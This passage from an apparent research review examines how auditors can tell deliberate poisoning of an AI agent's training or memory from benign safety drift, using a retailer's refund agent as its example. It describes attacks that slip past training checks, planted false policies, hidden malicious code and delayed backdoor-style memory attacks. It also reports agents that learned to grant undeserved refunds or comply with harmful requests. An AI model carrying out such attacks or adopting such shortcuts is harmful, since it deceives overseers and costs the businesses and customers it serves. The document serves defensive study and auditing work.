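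Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much honest runs differ by repeating the same training on ten kinds of graphics chip, then used the results to set their check's tolerance. The check compares gradients, the directions in which training pushes each weight, because later stages of an update can shrink the signs of an attack. With fixed training settings, it wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. When they reused the tolerance for other data, settings and chips, the highest rate of false rejections was 1.1%. The method added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements.

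Su and colleagues then tried an attack designed to stay within the tolerance while changing a few chosen predictions. It got past proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' test for claimed data in at least one setting each, but never past Su and colleagues' own check. Su and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and they limit their claim to attacks that visibly change the gradients. They do not cover attacks on the optimiser's state, the running averages that many training methods keep alongside the weights.

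A replay can fail without any tampering, for example because the contractor noted the wrong software version or lost a random seed. Xia and colleagues' software reports an inconclusive result if the auditor's own run crashes, but rejects the record if the trainer cannot produce a checkpoint. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to accept the work, but deciding whether the contractor cheated takes further inquiry, because an honest contractor can lose a file.

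### Storage, secrecy and scale

Saved checkpoints take up a lot of space. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints take up 1.4 terabytes, excluding the optimiser's state. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by committing to the checkpoints after each pass through the data and keeping only the segments that the auditor draws. Su and colleagues keep evidence only at the ends of long intervals. With intervals of 2,000 steps, they stored about 2,000 times less than if they had saved every step.

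Replay also requires the trainer to show the auditor weights and data, and the retailer's data include customers' conversations. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Su and colleagues' method does not keep data private once a dispute begins.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it lets a trainer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer publishes digests of the data and starting weights, along with a proof for each pass through the data. Such proofs are slow to produce. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system for LoRA training whose makers report that proofs take 122 to 249 seconds per step. Xia and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 seconds to train one step, though the two setups may not be comparable.

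*PoLO* (2025) avoids re-running training by hiding a watermark in each checkpoint, derived from the one before. The auditor checks the watermark and the model's accuracy, so an attacker gains nothing by forging training logs. But neither check shows which data the trainer used. Su and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer could manipulate the training while preserving a watermark.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a form of replay that needs less computation, using models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Their software takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats 1% of the updates. An attacker who changes the weights between updates has to change a great many weights to keep the fingerprint the same, which makes the change easier to detect. With this software, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times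 as long. They measured this over 100 million tokens, far fewer than a full training run would use.

Liu and Sharma's software detected secretly added data almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning, while Choi and colleagues' test for claimed data was unreliable on such additions. But Liu and Sharma spread the added data evenly over the run. Re-running a random 1% of updates has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 affected updates, but only a 1% chance if the attacker puts all the data into one update. The system also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or copy it.

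A contractor's fine-tuning job for a retailer is well within the range of these tests, but the largest commercial models are outside it. The 14-billion-parameter result comes from a single run of 300 steps, and no one seems to have publicly replayed the training of a model that used thousands of chips.

### Faithful training on poisoned data

A perfect replay shows that the contractor trained as promised on the recorded data. Berghoff warned in 2020 that it does not show that the data are free of manipulation, and Xia and colleagues exclude from their threat model harmful data that the trainer has properly recorded. Replaying the recorded conversations from the fifty false accounts, like replaying their ratings, would only reproduce the corrupted weights.

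World models, which predict the consequences of actions, for example to help a robot plan its movements, have the same problem. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how errors in what such a model observes can persist through later updates, whether they came from incomplete data or deliberate manipulation. Wang and colleagues think attributing a failure requires distinguishing these causes. Having intact checkpoints doesn't make that possible, because a faithful update preserves both kinds of error.

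The training transcript becomes useful again once other evidence has identified suspect data. Suppose the retailer uses account records to find 400 suspicious conversations, the first in segment 60 of 100. The auditor can restore the checkpoint from before that segment, rerun segments 60 to 100 without the suspect conversations, and compare the two models on the weekly test. The auditor should keep the rest of the data in its original order. Under Choi and colleagues' scheme, removing even one item would produce a new seed and reshuffle everything, so the auditor could not tell whether any improvement came from removing the conversations or from the new order.

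## Experiments on learning without an attacker

Even if a replay shows that the contractor trained honestly, the retailer's agent may still pay too many refunds. To decide whether that points to tampering, an auditor needs to know how much such systems change when nobody interferes with them. Since September 2025, several research groups have measured this by running the same safety tests on an agent before and after it learns from ordinary tasks.

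### Four routes of change

Shao and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, covering all four parts in their notation: model, memory, tools and workflow.

Some AI systems train on tasks they create themselves. One of these, Absolute-Zero, makes up coding problems, solves them, checks the answers by running the code, and adjusts its weights. The experiments covered four versions, built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In all four, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two versions specialised in code had refused about a third of requests for malicious programs before self-training. Afterward, one refused 5% and the other 0.6%. In a separate run of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

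Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the training problems and solutions that one model had generated, so these did not explain its decline in safety. They then trained a fresh copy to imitate the correct solutions, instead of rewarding it for solving problems, and the copy became even less safe. They suspect that pressure to perform well can overwrite shallow safety training, though they call this test preliminary. If they are right, an auditor could fail to find the cause of a decline even after inspecting every training example.

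The memory experiment used SE-Agent, which condenses its past attempts into strategies. The agent worked through 50 programming tasks in three rounds while its weights stayed fixed. Before these tasks, it refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code. Afterwards, with its strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and its attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it carried out) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor fully complied. The test may overstate the effect of memory, because the prompt with the strategies also encouraged the agent to draw on earlier successful work, which the first prompt did not mention.

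The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps. After 20 rounds of practice on programming exercises, its best design had the model write three answers and then pick one. With this seemingly harmless change, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The model tended to pick detailed answers, which could also be more dangerous. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

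To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents based on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might write a program to unpack an archive in the first task, then reuse it in the second on an archive that could overwrite system files. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt code repositories in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and even the best model refused only 7.28% of them. This result does not measure benign drift, because outside the laboratory somebody would have to plant the code.

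The same learning usually made the agents better at their work. SE-Agent went from solving 46% of its 50 programming tasks to solving 60%, and AFlow's design raised accuracy on programming exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%. A company that checked only performance would have approved both changes.

### How good ratings teach a shortcut

The refund agent learns from memories of rated conversations. Shao and colleagues tested this kind of learning with AgentNet's memory format, which shows the agent examples of past actions and the success rate of each type of action. In the customer service version, an interaction counts as a success if the customer's satisfaction score is 90 or higher.

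Suppose that 18 of 20 refunds earned such a score, but only 9 of 30 explanations of the returns policy did. The agent then has success rates of 90% and 30%, which don't reflect whether the customers were entitled to a refund. If it always picks the action with the higher rate, it will offer a refund even to someone who only asked how exchanges work.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write down the general rule behind memories of this kind. After task $t$, the agent adds the query $q_t$ and the strategy $s_t$ to its memory $M_t$ if the reward for the task, $r_t$, exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Otherwise the memory stays as it was:

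$$M_{t+1}=\begin{cases}M_t\cup\{(q_t,s_t)\} & \text{if } r_t>\delta\\ M_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule sets a minimum for success but not for safety or honesty, so an unsafe shortcut that earns high rewards will always pass, and the agent will retrieve it for similar tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts could eventually fill almost the whole memory, but they offer this as an extreme possibility and do not prove it.

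Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance to test whether models would follow such memories. Each case included six past experiences, three successful and three unsuccessful. Without the memories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With them, the models gave unsafe answers in 191 of 280 tests in the run that people also checked, ranging from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Because the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the results measure how readily a model follows a misleading memory, but not how often ordinary work produces one.

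They also ran a simulation in which the agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. The agent remained safe until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with high ratings.

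The result comes from one run with ten test questions, so each answer changes it by ten percentage points. The ratings may also be unrealistic. The rating instructions in the paper's appendix are for a sales scenario, in which the simulated customer is supposed to give a high score only if the salesperson lies about the product. If the refund simulation used similar instructions, its customers taught the agent worse habits than real customers would. Even so, a real customer could easily give a high rating for an undeserved refund.

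In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a 40-case test of the same design on 11 newer models. Ten models gave unsafe answers in 62.5% to 80% of cases with memories, compared with 10% to 20% without them, where nearly all the unsafe answers were in sales. In the customer service cases, adding memories raised the rate of unsafe answers from at most 10% to at least 90% for all ten. The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers with or without memories. The two papers share several authors, so the results are not fully independent confirmation, and each model faced only ten cases per field.

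Liu and colleagues also repeated the tool tests. Agents reused their own tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and adopted 82% to 95% of the repositories that contained hidden malicious code. The paper reports a rate of zero before learning, but for tool reuse the rate is zero by definition, because only unsafe results from a tool the agent had already stored are counted.

### Harmless tasks and the habit of acting

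In the refund simulation, customers rewarded the wrong behaviour. An agent can also become less safe when its tasks are harmless and nobody gives it misleading ratings. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The weights stayed fixed and only the agents' memories grew.

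On the web, the agents practised on WebArena, a set of realistic shopping sites, forums and other websites. They then faced two sets of safety tests, the 100 harmful browser tasks in BrowserART and the 657 test cases in the web part of Agent-SafetyBench. In a simulated home, they practised on 269 harmless chores before receiving 269 dangerous instructions.

In the first experiment, the researchers built the memories in advance and then froze them. The attack success rate rose for every model on every test, by 6 to 14 percentage points on the browser tasks, about 3 to 12 on the household tasks, and about 2 to 7 on the other web test. On the browser tasks, for example, GPT-4o's rate went from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

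In the second, the agents kept adding memories as they worked. Zhao and colleagues tested them every 20 steps in the home and every ten steps on the web. The attack success rate generally rose early and then stayed high, and no model regained its original level of safety. One agent, based on Qwen3-32B, continued for more than 800 steps, and its rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continued decline in safety, but a three-point change in a single run could be partly due to chance. The run is better evidence that safety did not recover on its own than that it kept getting worse.

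To test whether a longer prompt had caused the loss by distracting the model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of about the same length. GPT-4o then complied with 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 37% originally and 51% with memories. Two models became slightly safer in the home with the longer instructions, so the added text may itself have had some protective effect. Agents that retrieved seven or nine memories at a time were also less safe than agents that retrieved one or three.

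Annotators then examined cases in which the memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory contained steps that had been harmless in the original task, such as lighting something or opening a container and placing an object inside. These memories included no guidance on when to refuse a task.

In some cases, however, the memory had only fixed the format of the agent's answer, and the agent had previously counted as safe because its response was unusable. Such cases made up 18% to 39% of the examined changes in the home and up to 17% on the browser tasks, depending on the model. The agent had become more competent, but the test counted this as a loss of safety. An auditor should therefore check whether the earlier version refused a harmful request or merely failed to carry it out.

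Cheng and colleagues tested whether accurate feedback would keep agents trustworthy as they learned. The agents started with empty memories and worked through harmless problems in mathematics, science, programming and tool use. After each problem, they received only a correct report of whether their final answer was right. Trustworthiness, which covered safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, generally fell as performance improved, though in some fields it fluctuated.

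### The size and shape of benign drift

Learning can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The agents could rewrite a file that held their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents based on four models and tested them with 30 prompt injections. Fewer attacks succeeded against each of the four, though for two models the difference was a single case. Of the forum's 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety, so the agents had probably picked up security advice. The forum also contained posts that attacked agents, so the experiment was not completely free of attackers.

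The first four rows of the table come from Shao and colleagues, the next two from Zhao and colleagues, and the last three from Liu and colleagues.

| System and part that changed | Amount of learning | Safety measure, before and after | Shape of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero 7B coder (weights) | Self-training; 200 steps in the separate run | Safe answers: 70.5% to 63.5% | Gradual in the separate run |
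| SE-Agent (memory) | 3 rounds on 50 tasks | Refusals: 99.4% to 54.4% | Unknown, two measurements |
| Simulated refund agent (memory) | 100 rounds | Ten test questions: stable, then much less safe | Sudden, at round 60 |
| AFlow (workflow) | 20 rounds | Refusals: 36.3% to 5.6% | Unknown, two measurements |
| GPT-4o on the web (memory) | 106 tasks | Attack success: 37% to 51% | Early rise, then persistently high |
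| Qwen3-32B on the web (memory) | Over 800 steps | Attack success: about 52% to over 55% | Slow rise, no recovery |
| GPT-5.2 in customer service (memory) | Supplied experiences | Unsafe answers: 0% to 100% | Unknown, two measurements |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in customer service (memory) | Supplied experiences | Unsafe answers: 0% to 0% | No change |
| OpenClaw with Qwen3-32B (core instructions) | 48 hours on a forum | Attack success: 53.3% to 33.3% | Safer, two measurements |

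The studies use different measures, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable. Shao and colleagues contrast gradual change in weights with sudden change in memory, but they followed only a few systems over time. The memory experiments by Zhao and colleagues produced both an early rise and a slow one. An auditor therefore can't tell from the shape of a change which part of the configuration caused it or whether tampering was involved.

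These experiments show that harmful drift can occur without an attacker, but not how common it is. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had learned had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 in 3,435 (24%) for agents that had not. Its researchers used stress tests to find these cases and caution that the cases may not be representative. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), the mean attack success rate in new sessions was only 1.5% after harmless experience, compared with 13.1% after malicious exposure. That study scored ordinary tasks in the new sessions, while Zhao and colleagues gave their agents harmful requests. An agent may become more willing to obey a harmful request and still rarely cause harm during ordinary work.

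*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey from October, sets out three requirements for a proper test of benign drift: the tasks must contain no attacks, the safety tests must stay the same, and researchers must record which evidence the agent kept, rejected and never had. The retailer could run a small version of this test with a copy of its agent and conversations that staff have checked. That would give a better estimate of expected drift than any figure in the table, because the results vary so much between systems.

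The retailer should also run the test for more than a few days, because its agent may change quickly at first and then settle at a less safe level, as the web agents did.

Comparing peer copies can also mislead. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that failures were concentrated in a few learning paths, so average performance could improve while an individual agent became much worse. A single misleading rating might therefore make one of the retailer's twenty copies behave very differently from the rest without any attack.

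Therefore, neither a sudden change nor a loss of safety shows tampering by itself. Suppose the retailer finds that ordinary learning causes a sudden drop in safety in 20% of quarters, and estimates that tampering would cause such a drop 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2.5. If the auditor initially put the chance of tampering at 1%, the drop raises it to only about 2.5%. The auditor would learn more by searching the log for the conversation or update that came just before the drop, as Shao and colleagues did, and then checking who was behind it.

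### What reduced the drift, and at what cost

The simplest remedy was a one-sentence instruction to the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. With it, SE-Agent's attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. The agent still solved 60% of its programming tasks, so Shao and colleagues found no loss in performance, but its safety did not return to the original level.

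Liu and colleagues tried a similar instruction on newer models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two other models became less safe in sales. In the customer service cases, which most resemble the retailer's, the ten susceptible models still gave unsafe answers 70% to 100% of the time.

Warnings about tools helped more against hidden malicious code than against the agents' own mistakes. When Liu and colleagues reminded Claude Sonnet 4.5 that outside code might be unsafe, the share of malicious repositories it adopted fell from 86% to 3%, but its rate of unsafe tool reuse stayed at 40%.

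One Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers fell from 64% to 59.5% during self-training. To repair the changed weights, Shao and colleagues gave the model extra safety training on 1,000 examples, which raised the share to 62.75%. This required outside data, more computation and human supervision. For AFlow, they added a warning to the step that chose between answers, but refusals rose only from 5.6% to 13.1%. This fix also required someone to find the faulty step first.

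Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled whether the resulting memories showed the agent refusing, complying or doing both. Memories of refusals limited the rise in attack success, even alongside memories of compliance. But the agents also became too cautious and completed fewer harmless tasks. A refund agent that became too cautious would reject valid claims, so the retailer's weekly test includes 100 of them.

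TAME, the system that Cheng and colleagues built, uses a second component to review memories. After each task, this evaluator estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to the result. The system then updates the memory's usefulness score $Q$:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q+\alpha c(r-Q)$$

Here $c$ is the memory's contribution, from 0 to 1, $r$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a memory with a score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.8 rises to 0.7 after a success and falls to 0.3 after a failure. The evaluator also gives each new memory a note about possible risks, which the agent sees whenever it retrieves the memory.

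TAME was 14.6 percentage points more accurate than the best existing method when tested with GPT-5.2 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, so its safeguards did not seem to reduce performance. Cheng and colleagues describe its trustworthiness as "competitive", which is a weaker claim than that the drift has gone. The usefulness score still depends only on success at the task. If the retailer measured success by five-star ratings, memories of undeserved refunds would still rise in the ranking, and only the attached notes would discourage the agent from following them.

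Another option is to test each update before accepting it. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, such checks halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Their results agreed with later performance on new tasks only about 56% of the time. The checks prevented some bad updates by being stricter, but they were no better at telling good updates from bad ones.

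## Experiments that set learning against tampering

To find out whether a detector can tell tampering from learning, researchers have to attack some systems, let others learn undisturbed, and count how often the detector raises an alarm on each. Few studies of agents have done all of this. The problem is older than agents, and the first attempts to solve it came from work on data streams, where a model classifies items as they arrive and has to adapt as they change.

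### False drift in data streams

When customers' tastes shift or a sensor breaks, a model trained on last year's data starts to make more mistakes. Researchers call this kind of change in the data *concept drift*. A drift detector looks for these changes so that the model can adapt.

In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) listed three ways in which drift caused by an attacker differs from ordinary drift. Only the malicious items change. The change depends on the deployed model, because the attacker probes that model to learn what it lets through. And the change is always meant to make that model fail.

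An auditor can check whether the wording of invalid refund claims has changed while valid claims have stayed the same, and whether the new wording fools the live agent but not one built on a different model. If both are true, an attacker is a more likely explanation than a general change in customers, although people swapping tips on a forum could leave the same signs.

Sethi and Kantardzic built Predict-Detect, a system that combines several classifiers and provides honeypots, regions of the input space where attack samples are likely to collect. In simulated attacks on cybersecurity data, it detected the drift and recovered from it using correct labels for less than 6% of items on average. Conventional detectors that also relied on partly labelled data missed the attacks. The system fails if an attacker learns enough about the training data to imitate legitimate items perfectly, because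 no classifier using the same features can then tell the two apart. Hossain and colleagues later proved a similar limit for memories.

These attackers disguised their inputs to get past a trained model. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) studied poisoning instead, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. Many drift detectors make poisoning easier because they have two levels of alarm. At a warning, the system starts saving recent items and trains a replacement model on them. At a full alarm, it switches to the replacement. An attacker who sends enough false items can set off both alarms, and the system will replace a sound model with one trained on the attacker's data.

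Korycki and Krawczyk contrast adversarial drift, which an attacker causes by poisoning data, with valid drift, which comes from a real change in the source of the data. They distinguish attacks that poison individual items from attacks that poison a whole concept by creating a consistent false pattern across many items. Either kind of attack can make a system adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its adaptation to a real one.

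Their description of incremental drift shows why the two are hard to separate. While the data move from an old distribution $D_0$ to a new one $D_1$, item number $j$ comes from the mixture

$$p_j=(1-\alpha_j)D_0+\alpha_j D_1$$

where $\alpha_j$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. If 5% of claims used to lack a receipt and 45% will lack one at the end, the share halfway through is 25%. It is 25% whether honest customers have changed their habits or an attacker is slowly adding false claims.

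Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data and tries to reconstruct each new item from it. Reconstruction errors rise when the data no longer fit the description. They changed the training procedure to reduce the influence of corrupted items. They also proposed Relative Loss of Robustness, which measures how much a detector's performance drops as researchers inject more false drift into the stream.

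They report that the detector was highly robust both on fully labelled streams and on streams with few labels. Reducing the influence of odd items is a natural defence against scattered poison. A poisoned concept is harder to resist in principle, because a real change also produces many consistent items. In either case, the detector helps the system decide whether to adapt, but an auditor who wants to know who sent the data needs other evidence.

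The closest successor to this work is the control-chart study by Helm and colleagues, which compared benign drift with hostile drift in groups of agents. Other recent experiments use agents with a written memory. Unlike with a trained classifier, an auditor can remove a single entry from the memory, leave the weights unchanged, and run the system again.

### Sixty-four failures and who got the blame

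Ahad and colleagues, whose indistinguishability theorem claimed too much, also had three agents prepare reports from a shared memory of 90 genuine documents. They then added one of 70 false policies, 50 about finance and 20 about health care, each meant to make the agents include an identifier that the rules prohibit. The main results exclude five policies that had no measurable effect. The other 65 raised the share of agents that broke the rule by 51 to 69 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

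The researchers ran three attribution methods from an earlier project, Who&When, on the logs of 64 failures that they knew a false policy had caused. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third labeled all 64 ambiguous. In the earlier project, attribution was correct for about 53.5% of ordinary failures.

All 64 failures in the test came from memory, so a method that always blamed memory, without reading the logs, would have scored 64 out of 64. The result shows that one method leans heavily towards blaming the model, but not whether any of the methods can tell the two causes apart. To measure that, Ahad and colleagues would also have needed failures that the model caused.

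They did include a control for ordinary learning in another experiment. For 14 of the most effective policies and four models, they compared a poisoned memory with a clean one over 20 sessions. In both, the agents saved their own reports and read them back later. If $A(T)$ is the share of outputs that break the rule after $T$ sessions, the share of safety that a system retains is

$$S(T)=\frac{1-A(T)}{1-A(0)}$$

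A system whose violations rose from 20% to 60% would retain half its safety, because the share without violations would fall from 80% to 40%. The poisoned systems retained 19% of their safety after five sessions and the same after 20. The clean systems scored about 114%, so on average they became slightly safer.

Ahad and colleagues summarise this by writing that the attack degrades safety 5.6 times beyond benign accumulation. The figure compares how much safety remained. After some weighting, the poisoned systems kept 17.9% as much safety as the clean ones, and 1 divided by 0.179 is 5.6. It does not mean that the poisoned systems lost safety 5.6 times as fast, since the clean systems did not lose safety on average.

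The averages also obscure some overlap. Six of the 56 clean systems produced more of the prohibited identifiers with no false policy in memory, because two of the models tended to generate medical identifiers anyway. An auditor who examined one of those six without the comparison might have suspected an attack.

The measured violation rate also varied greatly with the counting method. It was 19% when counted by searching for the literal identifier, and 88% when a language model judged the meaning of each report. Ahad and colleagues explain that many reports conveyed the identifier without using its name. The model's judgments may well be correct, but the estimate of the attack's severity depends heavily on them.

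Checks on the text of the documents performed badly. A classifier trained to recognise memory poisoning flagged nothing at any of 508 checkpoints. A-MemGuard, a defence that checks memories for consensus, missed half of the false policies and blocked 8 of 10 genuine ones. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing false policies that human raters found plausible and not very worrying. The memory-poisoning classifier caught every sample of two older attacks.

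Provenance labels did better, blocking 107 of 110 attacks. The system labeled each uploaded document as external when it entered memory and kept the label in later sessions. When an agent retrieved a labeled document, the system removed any instruction about which data fields to include. FIDES, an earlier system whose labels last for only one session, lost the relevant label in 101 of the 110 attacks, and all 101 succeeded.

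The labels restrict honest and hostile documents alike, so the disruption to the retailer would depend on how many real policies arrive from outside. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that summaries can still lose the mark and that a reworded instruction may get past the filter.

All of these results come from the researchers' own small collection of documents, and nearly all come from one combination of agent software and memory store. In a pilot on different software, four of five false policies still worked. Nobody seems to have repeated the main experiments independently.

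### The removal test on the refund agent

Ahad and colleagues' most useful tool for an auditor is the removal test, which they call counterfactual composition testing. Suppose the refund agent, on day 90, pays about 80 of the 400 old requests that do not qualify, when the plan allows 16. The retailer's staff could apply the test like this:

1. They copy the agent with its model, system prompt, memory and documents, so that the test cannot affect customers.
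2. They run the 400 requests three times with nothing removed. The agent wrongly pays 84, 79 and 88, so the problem is reproducible. If most of the runs had stayed within the limit, the test would end here without a result.
3. They rank the memories and documents by how often the agent retrieves them.
4. They remove the top item, the genuine returns policy, and run the requests three more times. The agent still pays about 80, so they put the policy back.
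5. They remove the next item, a note about a grateful customer, with the same result, and put it back too.
6. They remove the document that waives proof of a defect. The agent now pays 9, 12 and 7. Most of these runs are within the limit, so the test names this document as the cause.

The staff should add two checks to the published procedure. First, they should run the 100 valid claims, because an agent that refused every claim would also pass step 6. Then they should restore the document and confirm that the wrong payments return.

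This search takes four rounds of three runs, or 4,800 requests. The number of requests depends heavily on the ranking. If the agent had 9,000 memories and the cause came last, the staff would need about 10.8 million.

In the experiments, the test found the planted document in 21 of 24 cases (87.5%). In a 25th case the violation did not recur in step 2, and counting that case as a failure lowers the rate to 84%. The three misses among the 24 all involved the same model, which kept producing patient identifiers after the false policy was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the agents' saved reports. The refund agent could behave similarly if it had already written the false policy into its own notes.

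The test raised no false alarms in 14 benign scenarios, but a method with a true false alarm rate of 19% would do the same about once in 20 tries. Moreover, if the benign scenarios contained no violations, the test would have stopped at step 2 every time and could not have raised a false alarm. The result is little evidence of how the test handles the hard case for an auditor, an agent that breaks the rules because of something it learned legitimately.

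If 300 similar notes about well-rated refunds had made the agent generous, removing any one of them would probably change almost nothing, and the test would not reveal a cause. The test therefore separates harm that depends on one entry from harm that is spread over many. This often matches the difference between a planted document and gradual learning, but not always. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, a single well-rated refund seemed to set off the collapse, and no one had planted it. Conversely, an attacker with fifty false accounts would leave hundreds of notes, none of which would cause the harm alone.

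The staff can partly get around this by removing entries in groups that share an origin, such as every note from the fifty accounts. As a control, they should try deleting an equal number of notes chosen at random. If the accounts are the cause, wrong payments should stay high after the random deletion.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

The removal test is too slow to run before every action, so *DriftGuard* replaces most of the replays with a prediction. During preparation, a language model rewrites one memory at a time to remove suspected harmful instructions and keep harmless facts. The agent then continues its task from the same point, three times with the original memory and three times with the rewritten one. The researchers record whether the rewriting changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a violation or rescued a failed task, deciding each by majority vote.

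A smaller model, trained on the results, estimates all four probabilities from what is known before the agent acts. The highest of the four is the memory's risk score. When the agent is in service, the system rewrites any memory whose score reaches a threshold, without running a replay.

The researchers tested the system on three collections of memory attacks. It found between 48% and 73% of the memories that caused drift when the threshold was set to falsely flag 10% of the others. MPBench was the hardest collection. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, 4.1% of the retrieved memories there caused drift, and the system found 55% of them. Out of 1,000 retrieved memories, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96, so roughly one alert in five would be right. Claude Opus 5, given a few worked examples and asked to rank the memories, found 40% at the same false alarm rate.

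The score depended heavily on the situation in which the agent retrieved a memory. Performance dropped on all three collections without the task's history, and dropped further when the history was in the wrong order. A sentence that is harmless in one task can be dangerous in another, which helps explain why filters that read each memory on its own do so poorly.

But *DriftGuard* does not separate learning from tampering, and does not claim to. It defines memory drift as the effect of an "adversarial or misleading memory", which would include a sincere note about an undeserved refund. The tests included both honest and poisoned memories, but no agents that had gone wrong through honest learning. This hardly matters to a company that only wants to prevent bad refunds, but an auditor deciding whether to call the police needs to tell learning from tampering.

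Both methods examine one memory at a time, so they can miss poison split across several entries. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that checks run when a memory is written also miss such entries, as well as entries that stay inactive until triggered. Testing combinations soon takes a lot of computation, because 100 memories form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Poison can spread to new entries too. *MemoryDojo* (2026) isolates this effect with a simple design. It places misleading text in a tool's result during one session and leaves the system prompt, the users' requests and all later tool results unchanged. Apart from random variation, any difference in later sessions must then have come through memory. It describes the process with two functions:

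$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is everything that happened in the session, and $U$ is whatever the system does to save it. At the start of the session, $\rho$ selects the memories $c_t$ that suit the user's request $x_t$.

An auditor who copies the agent's memory before and after every session can use the same idea. Comparing the copies from session 14 might show that the agent saved note A. The log of session 20 might show that it retrieved A and then saved note B, which repeats the same advice. If the auditor removes only A, B remains and the agent may behave as before. Removing both, and anything derived from B, is a fairer test of whether session 14 caused the behavior.

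### Attacks that wait

A single check can also come too early. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) describes an *IEEE Access* study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents that keep memories between sessions. The study covered four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The South African technology site Stuff carries an article by one of the researchers, from the University of Regina, who worked with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary.

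The researchers tracked the agent's behaviour through the whole sequence of interactions, as well as whether each attack succeeded. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could look normal for most of the sequence, and checks on individual steps missed them until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack took effect.

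Such a pattern would be a problem for the CUSUM chart, because its score falls during quiet periods. With an allowance of 0.5, three days at 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline raise the score to 3, and three days at 0.5 below it return the score to zero. When the next rise began, the score would no longer reflect the earlier one. An auditor who also recorded every rise, along with the memories written that day, could still connect the rises.

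This is why the researchers recommend testing whole sequences of interactions. Their study is weaker evidence on how to tell attacks from learning, because neither account mentions a comparison group of agents that learned without an attacker. Without one, there is no way to know how often an agent that had not been attacked would show the same late change or rise and fall. The Russian report also notes that simulated attacks do not show how common real ones are. But it cites a separate demonstration by Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, in which hidden instructions altered the session summaries of an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service and carried over into later sessions.

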